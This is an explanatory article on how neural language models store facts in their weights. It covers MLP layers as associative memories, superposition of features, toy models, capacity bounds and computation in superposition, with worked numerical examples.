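# Superposition and dense weight storage: how neural networks pack facts into shared directions

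## How a network can hold a fact in its weights

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text, and it learns facts as it learns to predict. Given the words "The capital of France is", a trained model continues with "Paris". It stores this fact in its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts and that then stay fixed, rather than in a table with a row for France. Many of the same weights also help answer unrelated questions. Researchers want to know how one set of numbers can hold so many facts, what drawbacks this sharing has, and whether the facts end up along directions like the principal components of the data, which are the directions in which the data vary most.

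In this field, a fact is an association that links a subject and a relation to an answer, such as "France" and "capital" to "Paris". *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes facts from memorised text. A model that has learned the fact can use it under any wording, while one that has memorised the sentence "Paris is the capital of France" may only be able to repeat it.

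### The parts of a transformer

Almost every large language model is a transformer. It splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up an embedding for each one, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The embedding is the starting value of the token's residual stream, a vector that every layer reads from and adds to. Because the layers only add to the stream, its value at any depth is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers, as *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) points out.

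Attention layers move information from one token's stream to another's. MLP layers (short for multilayer perceptron) work on each token separately. An MLP layer expands the vector, typically to four times its width, applies a nonlinearity and projects the result back. The units of the expanded vector are its neurons. In symbols, a layer with m neurons turns the input x into

f(k₁·x) v₁ + f(k₂·x) v₂ + … + f(kₘ·x) vₘ

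where f is the nonlinearity, often one that sets negative numbers to zero. The vector kᵢ determines which inputs excite neuron i, and vᵢ is what that neuron adds to the stream when it fires.

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) interprets this formula as a memory in which each key kᵢ matches a pattern in the text and retrieves a value vᵢ. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) treats the layer's second matrix as a single associative memory instead of interpreting each neuron separately. Kohonen and Anderson had each proposed this model of memory in 1972.

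The vectors that flow through the network are its activations, and the model computes them afresh for every text. Asking where a fact is can therefore mean asking where the weights store it or where it appears in the activations during recall. Experiments mostly locate the fact in the activations, and researchers infer from this where the weights store it.

### Following one recall

To find where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, stores facts, Meng and colleagues ran it on 1,000 factual statements and added noise to the subject's embeddings so that the model tended to lose the right answer. Then they restored the clean activations one place at a time. At the last token of the subject's name, restoring the output of middle MLP layers raised the right answer's probability by up to 6.6 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for attention. They concluded that these MLP layers store the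 fact, and supported the conclusion by rewriting weights in a single layer to change what the model said, for instance so that it placed Seattle's Space Needle in Paris.

Agarwal (2026), in *Relation Before Entity*, tested at which layers the relation and the specific answer take effect. He copied the activations at the last token of one prompt into another prompt, layer by layer, in four models with roughly 3 to 8 billion weights. Copying from a prompt about the language of France into one about its capital changed the answer to "French" from the middle layers on. Copying from a prompt about the capital of Japan changed the answer to "Tokyo" only in late layers. In the 32-layer Llama-3-8B, the relation took effect at layer 10 and the specific answer at layer 20. Information about France was available at its own token from the start but reached the position where the model produces the next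 word only in late layers.

In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026), Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg present the best evidence against a fact being held in a single slot. They tested 2,000 prompts in each of two models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. For each prompt, they looked for a minimal set of layers that had to process the subject for the model to answer correctly, meaning that no layer could be dropped from the set. These sets averaged about six layers in LLaMA and eight in Qwen, counting the embedding, and often skipped layers. In about 80% of cases, a different, deeper set also worked.

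Hochman and colleagues found those backup routes by intervening on the model, so they cannot tell whether it uses them in normal operation. Counting layers also doesn't show how a fact is arranged within a layer. Still, the result weakens the case that a successful edit shows where a fact is stored. If recall takes several necessary steps, an edit at any of them can change the answer, wherever the fact is stored.

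### Features as directions

Each layer outputs a vector, which has to carry information in a form the next layer can use. The leading hypothesis, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) did much to popularise, is that networks represent features as directions. A feature is a property of the input, such as "this text is in French", and it is present to the extent that the activations point along its direction.

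Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, write this out. If feature i has strength zᵢ and direction aᵢ, the activation vector is x = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … . A later layer measures feature i by taking the dot product of x with a probe vector bᵢ, and obtains

bᵢ·x = zᵢ(bᵢ·aᵢ) + the sum of zⱼ(bᵢ·aⱼ) over all other features j.

The first term is the wanted signal and the rest is interference. Two features can be read perfectly even if their directions partly overlap, as long as each probe is at right angles to the other feature's direction. But once a network stores more features than it has dimensions, some interference is unavoidable.

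How far the hypothesis holds depends on the feature and how it is defined. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have found directions in LLaMA2 7B for relations such as country to capital, whereas days of the week lie on a circle in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. It also describes a network trained on the board game Othello. Linear probes for "black piece" and "white piece" reached only 62–75% accuracy, but probes for the same pieces, labelled "my piece" and "your piece", reached 99%.

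Individual neurons are also directions, and they are somewhat special because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. The residual stream has no such preferred axes. Rotating the stream and adjusting every connected matrix to match would not change the model's output, so there is no particular reason to expect a single coordinate of the stream to mean anything.

### The outer-product rule

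The simplest way to store associations in a matrix is to add them up. Take a key vector k for each question and a value vector v for its answer, and set

W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + … .

Each term is an outer product, a matrix whose entry in row r and column c is the r-th number of v times the c-th number of k. Recall works by multiplying W by a key, which gives the sum of all the stored values, each weighted by the dot product of its own key with the query key. In *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) then choose the candidate value that has the highest dot product with this sum.

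The key has to represent the subject and the relation together, because France has a language as well as a capital. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) uses the token "Jordan" to illustrate how an MLP layer can first combine features into one for the basketball player, then use that feature to retrieve associated facts such as "plays basketball".

Two facts in two dimensions are enough to show how the rule works and how it starts to fail. In this example, the value for Paris is (0, 1), the value for Tokyo is (1, 0), and we query the memory with the key for France's capital.

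| France key | Japan key | W, row by row | Result for France | Paris score | Tokyo score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1), (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | (0.28, 0.96) | (0.28, 0.96), (1, 0) | (0.28, 1) | 1 | 0.28 |
| (1, 0) | (0.28, 0.96) | (0, 1.04), (1, −0.29) | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |

In the first row the keys are orthogonal, meaning at right angles, and recall is clean. In the second they overlap slightly, with a dot product of 0.28, so the answer about France includes Tokyo with a weight of 0.28. Paris still has the higher score. But in a space with more dimensions, three more keys leading to Tokyo could also overlap with France's key by 0.28 each. Tokyo's score would then rise to 1.12, above Paris's, and the memory would return the wrong capital for France.

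The third row uses the same overlapping keys, but with the matrix that fits all the pairs with the least squared error. Meng and colleagues start from this version, and their edits add one new pair while disturbing the existing ones as little as possible. With two keys in two dimensions, the fit is perfect. When there are more keys than dimensions, the matrix can't recall arbitrary values exactly, but the right answer can still score highest. This is why a matrix can hold far more facts than its vectors have dimensions.

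Nichani and colleagues show that a single step of gradient descent, the standard training procedure, produces the plain outer-product sum under a simple loss. Further training improves on it. Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026) found in *Factual recall in linear associative memories* that, in the optimal matrix, correct answers score just above competing ones.

A real MLP layer also has a nonlinearity, but *MLPs are Hebbians* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the layer still equals an outer-product memory of its own inputs and outputs if the neurons' activations are used as the keys and corrected for the correlations among them. The examples must be varied enough for this correction to exist. The proof is close to an algebraic identity, since the "stored" values are whatever the layer already outputs. It therefore justifies describing any such layer as an associative memory,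 but doesn't show whether training stored the facts one by one.

### Sharing space and sharing weights

Features that overlap in activation space are easy to confuse with facts that share the same weights. The first row of the table shows the difference, because each fact there has its own cell in W. The 1 at the lower left stores Paris, and the 1 at the upper right stores Tokyo.

Suppose the vectors are rotated so that France has key (0.6, 0.8) and value (0.8, 0.6), and Japan has key (−0.8, 0.6) and value (0.6, −0.8). France contributes the rows (0.48, 0.64) and (0.36, 0.48), and Japan contributes (−0.48, 0.36) and (0.64, −0.48), so both facts now contribute to every cell of the matrix. The rows sum to (0, 1) and (1, 0), the same matrix as before. Recall is still perfect because the keys are still orthogonal.

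So facts can share all their weights without interfering, because interference comes from overlap between keys. You can't tell whether the finished matrix holds one fact per cell or two facts across four cells unless you know which vectors the rest of the network uses as keys. This is a large part of why you can't identify a particular slot where a fact is stored.

### Singular values and principal components

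Every matrix has a singular value decomposition, which also writes it as a sum of outer products. The input directions are orthogonal to one another, as are the output directions, and each input-output pair has a strength, called its singular value. The stored keys and values of a memory need not be orthogonal, so the pairs in the decomposition are generally not the stored facts.

The overlapping memory in the second row of the table has singular values of about 1.13 and 0.85. The pair of singular vectors with the larger value maps the sum of the two country keys onto the sum of the two capitals, and the other pair maps the difference between the keys onto the difference between the capitals. The first pair carries what France and Japan have in common and the second carries what distinguishes them, so recalling either capital takes both pairs, and neither is a fact by itself. In the orthogonal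 memory both singular values equal 1, so the decomposition isn't unique, and the one-fact-per-cell reading is as valid as the rotated one.

Principal components describe a cloud of data points rather than a weight matrix. A chart might have a dot for each of a thousand magazine articles, placed further right the more the article is about France and higher the more it is about wine. Because the two topics tend to go together, the dots form a cigar shape along the diagonal. The first principal component is the cigar's long axis, which represents France and wine together. The second is the short axis at right angles to it, which represents one topic without the other. If each topic score has a variance of 1 and the correlation between them is 0.8, the long axis accounts for 90% of the total variance. One can compute these axes by subtracting each topic's average from its scores and taking the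 singular value decomposition of the resulting table, which is why principal components and singular value decomposition are so often discussed together.

Principal components do appear in language models. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues found that in models with wide residual streams, the token embeddings occupy a fairly small fraction of the available dimensions. This finding only covers word vectors. For facts to lie along directions like principal components, the statistics of the data would have to shape the singular directions of the weights. The two-country memory only hints at how this could happen, by showing that overlapping keys are enough to produce a shared direction that nobody stored.

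### What "sparse" and "inefficient" can mean

Dense storage spreads each fact over many weights and uses each weight for many facts. Sparse storage is the opposite, but "sparse" has three common meanings. It can mean that few units are active at once, that few weights are nonzero, or that the model reads only a few of its parameters to answer a query, as when it looks up a handful of entries in a large memory table.

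An ordinary MLP layer reads more than half of its weights even when many of its neurons are inactive. In the 16-layer model that Geva and colleagues examined, a typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer. The layer has to compare the input with every key to determine which neurons are active, so it reads the whole first matrix. Even if it then skipped the value vectors of all inactive neurons, it would still read 55–75% of its weights.

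The charge that dense storage is inefficient is similarly loose. It could be a complaint about any of these:

- Bits per weight: how much information about facts each weight ends up carrying.
- Bits of physical memory. A weight may take up 16 bits on a chip however little of that space it uses for facts, and sparse formats need extra bits to record where their nonzero entries are.
- Computation per recall, counting both the arithmetic and the parameters that the hardware has to fetch for one answer.
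- Training needed per fact. In experiments on invented biographies, Zucchet and colleagues saw models stall before they learned anything about particular people, and the stall lengthened almost in proportion to the number of people.
- Ease of editing, or whether one can add or change a fact without harming its neighbours. When the same group trained their models further on new individuals, the facts already stored in the MLP layers quickly degraded.

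## Superposition: more features than dimensions

A residual stream with 4,096 dimensions can hold only 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model seems to need many more features than that. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al.) notes that language models store facts about people with modest public profiles, including several of the paper's authors, who presumably come up in far fewer than one in a million tokens. If a model used a separate dimension for each such person, most of its dimensions would be inactive most of the time. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks let feature directions overlap instead, and the interference is tolerable because rare features seldom occur together.

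A feature is sparse here if it is absent from most inputs, however many neurons the network uses to represent it.

### The definition

The current definition comes from Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, and Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, adopt it for their survey of the field. A network adds up n features along fixed directions in a space of m dimensions. A set of these features is in superposition if it meets two conditions:

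- Overlap: each feature's direction has a nonzero dot product with the direction of at least one other feature in the set.
- Recoverability: a single decoder, meaning a function that turns the activation vector into an estimate of every feature, recovers each feature in the set to within a stated tolerance.

R² measures how well the decoder recovers a feature. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the decoder's mean squared error to the feature's variance. A perfect decoder scores 1, and one that always outputs the feature's average scores 0.

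The definition needs the second condition because anyone can draw a thousand overlapping directions in a plane. This condition also means that whether something counts as superposition depends on the decoder. Prieto and colleagues call superposition linear when a linear decoder is good enough, and non-linear when only a non-linear decoder is.

Neither condition requires more features than dimensions. Two directions 80 degrees apart in a plane meet both, because a linear decoder can separate them perfectly. Elhage and colleagues reserve "superposition" for the stronger case, in which features outnumber dimensions. Shi and colleagues measure this with the "packing degree", the number of recoverable features per dimension. Orthogonal directions cannot have a packing degree above 1.

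### Mixed neurons and composed features

Researchers proposed superposition to explain polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, but a neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. Suppose one neuron responds only to French text and another only to mentions of wine. The feature directions are then (1, 0) and (0, 1). Rotating both by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Each neuron now responds to both features, but the directions are still at right angles, and rotating them back recovers both features exactly. Shi and colleagues use this case to show why the definition has to refer to directions rather than neurons.

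Polysemantic neurons, which respond to several features, can also arise by accident during training. The survey describes work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) on networks with enough neurons to give each feature its own. Random starting weights sometimes favoured the same neuron for several features, and noise or a penalty on activity then kept the features on that neuron. Superposition is therefore only one possible explanation for polysemantic neurons.

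A different confusion comes from the phrase "distributed representation", which people use both for superposition and for the composition of independent features. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, separates the two with an example from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe, which involves four shapes in four colours. A network could represent the sixteen coloured shapes in at least three ways:

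- With 16 neurons, one for each coloured shape.
- With 8 neurons, one for each shape and one for each colour. A red square activates two of them.
- With 4 neurons, by giving each coloured shape its own on-off pattern, since four neurons have 2⁴ = 16 patterns.

The 8-neuron code saves neurons through composition. It has no more features than neurons, and a later layer can pick out everything red by reading a single neuron. The 4-neuron code is an extreme form of superposition. It fits sixteen unrelated items into four neurons, but a linear readout generally can't pick out a colour or a shape, and no pattern is left to represent two items at once.

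Olah argues that the two strategies compete for the same patterns. If n features can appear in any combination, they need 2ⁿ patterns, so m on-off neurons can represent only m such features. If only one feature appears at a time, the same neurons can distinguish 2ᵐ features. Sparse features lie between these extremes. They sometimes appear together, but most combinations almost never occur, so a network can use the patterns for those combinations to represent additional features.

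### Two features in one dimension

Shi and colleagues work through the smallest example, which stores two features in a single number h. Each feature is either 0 or 1, and h is the first minus the second, so their directions are +1 and −1. The decoder estimates the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h), where ReLU is the nonlinearity that sets negative numbers to zero. The table shows the results when each feature is independently active 5% of the time.

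| Active features | Share of inputs | h | ReLU decoder | Best linear decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 90.25% | 0 | 0, 0 | 0.05, 0.05 |
| First only | 4.75% | 1 | 1, 0 | 0.55, −0.45 |
| Second only | 4.75% | −1 | 0, 1 | −0.45, 0.55 |
| Both | 0.25% | 0 | 0, 0 | 0.05, 0.05 |

The ReLU decoder is wrong only when both features are active, which happens on 0.25% of inputs. It then misses both, so its total expected squared error is 0.005, and each feature has an R² of about 0.95. Storing the first feature perfectly and dropping the second gives an expected error of 0.05, ten times as much, if the decoder always outputs 0 for the dropped feature. In general, when each feature is active with probability p, the expected error is 2p² with superposition and p with one feature dropped, so superposition has the lower error whenever p is below one half. If the decoder outputs the dropped feature's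 average instead of 0, the threshold falls to one third.

A linear decoder does much worse. Each feature contributes half of the variance of h, so the best linear function of h explains only half of the variance of either feature (R² = 1/2), however rare the features are. The total error is 0.0475, the same as for storing one feature and outputting the average of the other, so a network with a linear decoder would gain nothing by storing both.

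Researchers often test for a feature in a real model by fitting a linear probe, but a poor score doesn't show that the feature is absent. In this example, a linear probe would explain only half the variance of two features that a simple nonlinear readout recovers almost perfectly.

### The toy model that started the field

Elhage and colleagues trace the idea of superposition to Arora and colleagues, who suggested that the embedding of a word with several senses may be a sum of vectors for the separate senses. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues contributed a trained network in which superposition was directly visible because they had chosen the features themselves.

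The network's input x is a list of n feature values. The network compresses this list into m numbers, h = Wx, and then tries to reconstruct it:

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column i of W is the direction of feature i. The entry of WᵀW in row i and column j is the dot product of directions i and j, so the diagonal entries are the signal and the off-diagonal entries are interference. The bias b adds a constant to each output, which lets the network output the average of any feature it doesn't represent. A slightly negative bias also cancels small amounts of positive interference.

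The features' sparsity and importance both matter. Sparsity is the probability that a feature is zero on a given input; otherwise, its value is a random number between 0 and 1. Importance is the weight Iᵢ of a feature's error in the loss, which is the sum of Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² over all features. Language models have no explicit importance weights, but some features matter more than others for predicting text.

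In the best-known experiment, Elhage and colleagues trained the network to fit five features of differing importance into two dimensions:

| Sparsity | What the network learned | Features dropped |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (dense) | The two most important features at right angles | 3 |
| 80% | The four most important features as two pairs, with opposite directions within each pair | 1 |
| 90% | All five features, arranged as a pentagon | 0 |

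At 80% sparsity, each pair works like the one-dimensional example, and the pairs don't interfere with each other because they are at right angles. In a regular pentagon, each direction has a dot product of 0.31 with its two neighbours and −0.81 with the other two. The ReLU removes the negative interference when the feature itself is absent. The positive interference passes through, and the network limits it with a negative bias and slightly larger weights. The pentagon becomes worthwhile as collisions become rarer. Two or more of the five features are active on 26% of inputs at 80% sparsity, but on only 8% at 90%.

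The solution for dense features resembles principal component analysis. Without the ReLU, the network always finds this kind of solution, whatever the sparsity. In a linear network, the interference from adding another feature always increases the loss by at least as much as representing that feature reduces it, so the best solution keeps only the m most important orthogonal directions. Because the features in this experiment are independent, those directions are individual features rather than blends.

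In the original toy model, the alternative to superposition is storage that resembles principal component analysis. The distinction is less clear when features are correlated, as they are in real text.

The ReLU changes the balance when features are very sparse, because most nonzero inputs then contain only one feature. On those inputs, negative interference adds no error, since the ReLU sets the affected outputs to zero, which is their correct value. Elhage and colleagues saw the same pattern with 20 features in 5 dimensions and with 80 in 20. As sparsity rose, the less important features entered superposition first.

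Some of these changes are abrupt. For two features in one dimension, Elhage and colleagues calculated the loss of three solutions: keeping the first feature, keeping the second, or storing both in opposite directions. Each loss varies smoothly with sparsity and importance, but the best solution switches suddenly where two of the curves cross. Trained networks showed a similar pattern. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved a version without the bias exactly and found that when both features are common and important, the network can also give them nearly the same direction, which makes them indistinguishable.

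Researchers at Redwood Research and OpenAI also reproduced the basic results, though Redwood's group found that the boundaries between solutions look quite different with other nonlinearities. Elhage and colleagues suspected that the neat geometric shapes were partly a quirk of their model.

In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) studied the same architecture on a much larger scale, with 10,000 equally important features, about 50 of them active at a time. Narrow networks represented one group of features and gave the rest almost no space, even though all the features were statistically identical. Wider networks represented more features, until at a critical width they represented all of them. Even the narrow networks represented more features than they had dimensions.

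The explanation is a version of the trade-off in the two-feature example. Leaving a feature out adds the same loss at any width, whereas including it adds less loss as the network gets wider and interference weakens. Guo and colleagues calculate that the two losses become comparable at a width proportional to E log(n/E), where E is the average number of active features. When some features were more common than others, the network tended to represent the common ones first. If language models behave this way, a narrow model would lose the rarest features.

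### Why high-dimensional spaces have room

Five directions in a plane must overlap heavily, but almost any two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles. For example, in a space with m dimensions, a random direction can be built by flipping a coin to set each coordinate to +1/√m or −1/√m, which gives the direction a length of 1. The dot product of two such directions is the average of m numbers that are each +1 or −1 at random. These numbers mostly cancel out, so the dot product is typically about 1/√m in size, or 0.016 for 4,096 dimensions.

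Large overlaps are extremely rare. Garg and colleagues use a standard bound, under which two such directions overlap by more than μ with a probability of at most 2 exp(−mμ²/2). A space of m dimensions can therefore hold about exp(mμ²/4) directions with no overlap above μ. For μ = 0.1, this guarantees about 28,000 directions in 4,096 dimensions. Doubling the number of dimensions squares the number of directions, so 8,192 dimensions can hold about 780 million.

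Choosing the directions carefully can't reduce the overlaps much further. The Welch bound implies that when features far outnumber the m dimensions, some pair must overlap by at least about 1/√m, which is the typical overlap of random directions.

### How the decoder determines the width

Even when feature directions are nearly orthogonal, their small overlaps add up when several features are active at once. If k features are active in a layer of width m, each interferes with a given readout by about 1/√m. In the worst case, all the interference has the same sign and adds up to k/√m, so m must grow in proportion to k² to keep the total below a fixed limit. If the signs are random, most of the interference cancels and the total is only about √(k/m), so m only needs to grow in proportion to k.

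Results that seem to contradict each other often cover different cases and allow different decoders. In this table, n is the number of features and k is the largest number active at once.

| Decoder | What it must achieve | How the width grows |
|---|---|---|
| One linear map | Small error for every possible combination of active features | At most k² log n, at least (k²/log k) log(n/k) |
| One linear map | Small error for a given combination, with high probability | At most k log n |
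| Sparse optimisation | Exact recovery of every possible combination | At most k log(n/k) |

Garg and colleagues proved the nearly quadratic result. Their upper limit comes from random directions like those above. The lower limit is harder to prove, because a network could read a feature with a probe that points in a different direction from the feature. They show that this freedom doesn't help much. If the space is too narrow, some probe must overlap noticeably with many features, and an input can then activate the k features that interfere most with it.

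Sparse optimisation comes from compressed sensing, the mathematics of reconstructing a signal from fewer measurements than it has entries, which is possible if most of the entries are zero. One method, basis pursuit, finds the list of feature strengths with the smallest sum of absolute values among all those that could have produced the observed vector. It recovers the features exactly for suitable directions.

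Directions are suitable if different sparse inputs never produce nearly the same vector. Spreading the directions out is not enough. As Shi and colleagues point out, three directions at 120 degrees to one another are spread as widely as a plane allows. But if all three features are active with equal strength, their vectors sum to zero, and no decoder can distinguish this input from one with no active features.

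A single layer of a network can't run basis pursuit, which solves a new optimisation problem for every input. It can only apply a fixed linear map followed by a simple nonlinearity. Garg and colleagues prove that the nearly quadratic lower limit still holds when each probe has a bias and a nonlinearity such as ReLU. The limit applies to decoders that must handle every combination of features. It doesn't contradict the two-feature example, where the ReLU was decisive, because that example measured average error and accepted a failure whenever both features were active.

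Guarantees can require far fewer dimensions if the decoder may fail on some combinations of features. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, derives the middle row of the table by fixing a set of active features and asking how often a linear decoder fails on it when the directions are random. Suppose there are a million features, 50 are active at once, and every readout must be within 0.5 of the true value. By Vompa's formula, about 7,600 dimensions are enough for a 99% chance of success on a given combination. The construction by Garg and colleagues needs about 645,000 dimensions for a 99% chance of working on all combinations. Both widths are sufficient, but smaller ones might also work.

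The smaller number is more relevant to language models, which have widths in the thousands and need to work on typical text rather than on every possible combination of features. It rests on the assumption that the directions are unrelated to which features occur together, which is unlikely to be true after training. Models may also do better than a single linear readout. Vompa cites a proof by Liu and colleagues (2025) that transformers can carry out a form of sparse optimisation step by step, though the proof doesn't show that trained models do this.

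Under all three formulas, the number of features can grow exponentially with the width, but only if the number of active features stays fixed. Elhage and colleagues point out that it does not stay fixed in their toy model, where each feature has a set chance of being active, so adding features also adds active ones. The number of features can then grow only in proportion to the width, at a rate that depends on sparsity. Ignoring constant factors, the limit is about 22 features per dimension if each is active on 1% of inputs, and about 145 if each is active on 0.1%.

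### What "capacity" can mean

Shi and colleagues list seven quantities that researchers use when they discuss the capacity of a layer:

| Quantity | What it describes |
|---|---|
| Features per dimension | How many directions there are, whether or not a decoder can recover them |
| Feature capacity | The fraction of a dimension that one feature occupies |
| Welch bound | The smallest overlap that the worst pair of directions can have |
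| Linear-access width | The dimensions one linear map needs to recover every combination |
| Sparse-recovery width | The dimensions that are enough for sparse optimisation |
| Information-theoretic capacity | How many different activation vectors are distinguishable at a given precision |
| Computational capacity | How many functions a layer can compute, as opposed to store |

Feature capacity is the same quantity that Elhage and colleagues call feature dimensionality. For a feature with direction wᵢ, it is

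Dᵢ = |wᵢ|² / Σⱼ(ŵᵢ·wⱼ)²

where ŵᵢ is wᵢ scaled to length 1 and the sum includes feature i itself. A feature that overlaps with no other has a value of 1. Each member of an opposite pair has 1/2, and each corner of the pentagon has 2/5. These fractions can't add up to more than the number of dimensions, so they show how a network divides its space, but they don't show how well any decoder can read the features.

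The number of distinguishable vectors can be very different from the number of readable features. If each of 4,096 coordinates can take 256 distinguishable values, the vector can hold up to 32,768 bits. Specifying which 50 of a million features are active takes only about 780 bits. So even a vector with hundreds of features per dimension can use only a small fraction of its capacity in bits. The main constraint is that the next layer has to read the features with simple operations. This calculation applies to activations, not to the number of bits a weight can store.

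### Are the features real?

Although m numbers are enough to describe any vector with m coordinates, a list of more than m features can give a shorter description of each input. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) proves a version of this. Suppose that a network builds every vector from at most K features, that the features' directions are suitable for sparse recovery, and that the inputs cover all combinations of K features richly enough. Then no other suitable set of features can describe all the vectors exactly using fewer than K at a time. A set with fewer features in total must use at least 2K of them for some vectors.

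For example, someone who often sees a tree beside a sidewalk might invent the word "sidewalktree". The word saves effort until they see a tree on its own and have to describe it as "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk". The separate words "tree" and "sidewalk" work better across all situations.

The theorem assumes that such features exist, so Peng and colleagues also tested its consequences on two text-embedding models. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that learn a large set of directions and reconstruct each activation vector from a few of them. About 70% of the features found by autoencoders with roughly 4,000 directions had matches in every larger autoencoder, up to 131,072 directions. This is evidence that the features are not an artefact of the method, since artefacts should differ between autoencoders of different sizes.

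Autoencoders trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their features. For principal components, the overlap was mostly 0% and never more than 15%. This is evidence that sparse features are a more stable description of these vectors than principal components, which change with the mix of texts in the sample. It doesn't show that the models use those features in their computations, and other descriptions are still possible given the 30% without consistent matches.

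## Sharing neurons and weights between computations

To recall a fact, a network must combine existing features into a new one. This computation takes more room than storing features in readable form.

In the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", neither name alone is enough to produce "basketball", since Michael could be the swimmer Michael Phelps and Jordan could be the politician Barbara Jordan. The basketball feature should become active only when both names are present, which makes it a logical AND of two features.

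A linear map can't compute an AND, because it gives each first or last name a fixed contribution and adds the contributions up. The scores of Michael Jordan and Barbara Phelps must then have the same total as the scores of Michael Phelps and Barbara Jordan, since both totals count every name once. But an AND should give Michael Jordan a score of 1 and the other three combinations 0, which would make the totals 1 and 0. A single ReLU neuron can compute the AND. If each name is 1 when present and 0 when absent, ReLU(Michael + Jordan − 1) equals 1 for Michael Jordan and 0 otherwise.

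If each pair needed its own neuron, a network could store only as many pairs as it has neurons. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 36,864 MLP neurons and probably stores more facts than that. Some interpretability researchers therefore argue that language models memorise facts through computation in superposition, where a layer computes more functions than it has neurons by sharing neurons between them. They infer this from counting, and there are other possible ways to store more facts than neurons.

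### Half a million ANDs from 10,000 neurons

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, show how such sharing could work. Their network receives n inputs that are each on or off, with only a few on at once, and has to make the AND of every possible pair readable. A thousand inputs form 499,500 pairs. The construction has three steps:

1. Connect each neuron to a random subset of the inputs, with a weight of 1 for every input in the subset and 0 for the rest.
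2. Give each neuron a bias of −1 and a ReLU. Its output is then the number of active inputs in its subset minus 1, or 0 if none is active.
3. To read the AND of two inputs, average the outputs of all neurons whose subsets contain both.

Suppose there are 10,000 neurons and each subset contains a random 5% of the thousand inputs. A neuron then has about 50 inputs and takes part in about 1,225 pairs, while each pair has about 25 neurons. The average readings for "Michael AND Jordan" would be:

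| Active inputs | Average reading |
|---|---|
| Michael and Jordan | 1 |
| Michael, Jordan and one other | 1.05 |
| Michael and one other | 0.05 |
| Two others | 0.0025 |
| Michael only | 0 |

If Michael and an unrelated feature are active, a neuron whose subset contains both gives a false alarm. Only about 5% of the Michael–Jordan neurons have the unrelated feature in their subsets, so averaging over all the Michael–Jordan neurons reduces the false alarm to 0.05. With many active inputs, these false alarms would add up, so the construction depends on sparsity.

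These are averages, so some pairs will have larger errors. Hänni and colleagues prove a stronger result, in which the error stays below a limit ε for every pair and every permitted input. For a fixed number of active inputs, this requires a width proportional to log⁸n/ε². That width grows far more slowly than the number of pairs, but Shi and colleagues calculate that log⁸n alone is about 25 billion for a million inputs. The theorem therefore describes how the width grows but can't be used to estimate the size of a real layer.

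In that version, every input has its own coordinate. When the inputs are in superposition, the layer can read them only approximately, and the required width grows roughly as the square root of n.

Hänni and colleagues also prove that the AND of any two inputs can be read from a sufficiently wide layer with random weights. The readout adds up the neurons whose weights for the two inputs have the same sign and subtracts the others. Weights with the same sign reinforce each other, so those neurons respond more strongly on average when both inputs are active. A probe could therefore find "Michael AND Jordan" in a network that has learned nothing about basketball, so finding a combined feature with a probe is weak evidence that the model uses it.

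### Why computing takes more room than storing

For a fixed number of active features, the width needed to store q features grows only with the logarithm of q. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) proved that computing q features takes much more width. Their network must compute q chosen ANDs, each with an assigned place in the output. The same architecture must handle every possible assignment by changing only its weights.

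The proof is a counting argument. Different assignments require different weights, so the weights must have at least as many possible settings as there are assignments. A million ANDs can go in 1,000,000! different orders, and specifying one takes about 18.5 million bits. At 16 bits per weight, that is roughly 1.2 million weights, which would fill a square matrix about 1,075 neurons wide.

In general, computing q features takes at least on the order of q log q bits of weights. If a network has a fixed number of square layers and a fixed number of bits per weight, its width must grow at least in proportion to √(q log q), so m neurons can compute at most on the order of m²/log m features. These limits have the same form if the network may be wrong on a fixed share, below one half, of the relevant inputs.

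Adler and Shavit also built a network that comes close to this limit, with a width proportional to √q log q when at most two inputs are active. For k active inputs, the network must be larger by a factor of about k2ᵏ log n. With ten active inputs, k2ᵏ is 10,240.

With n inputs in superposition, the all-pairs network computes about n²/2 ANDs with a width of roughly √n. Adler and Shavit's formula would require a width of at least about n, but Shi and colleagues explain that the limit covers a different kind of task. There is only one way to compute all pairs, so the weights don't have to specify which task to perform.

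Facts are more like Adler and Shavit's task, because nothing about the names "Michael" and "Jordan" implies basketball. A model could use a universal layer to make every pair of names readable, but it would still need weights to specify which pairs lead to which answers. Sharing can reduce the number of neurons but not the number of bits the weights must hold, since the counting argument applies to any architecture, with or without superposition.

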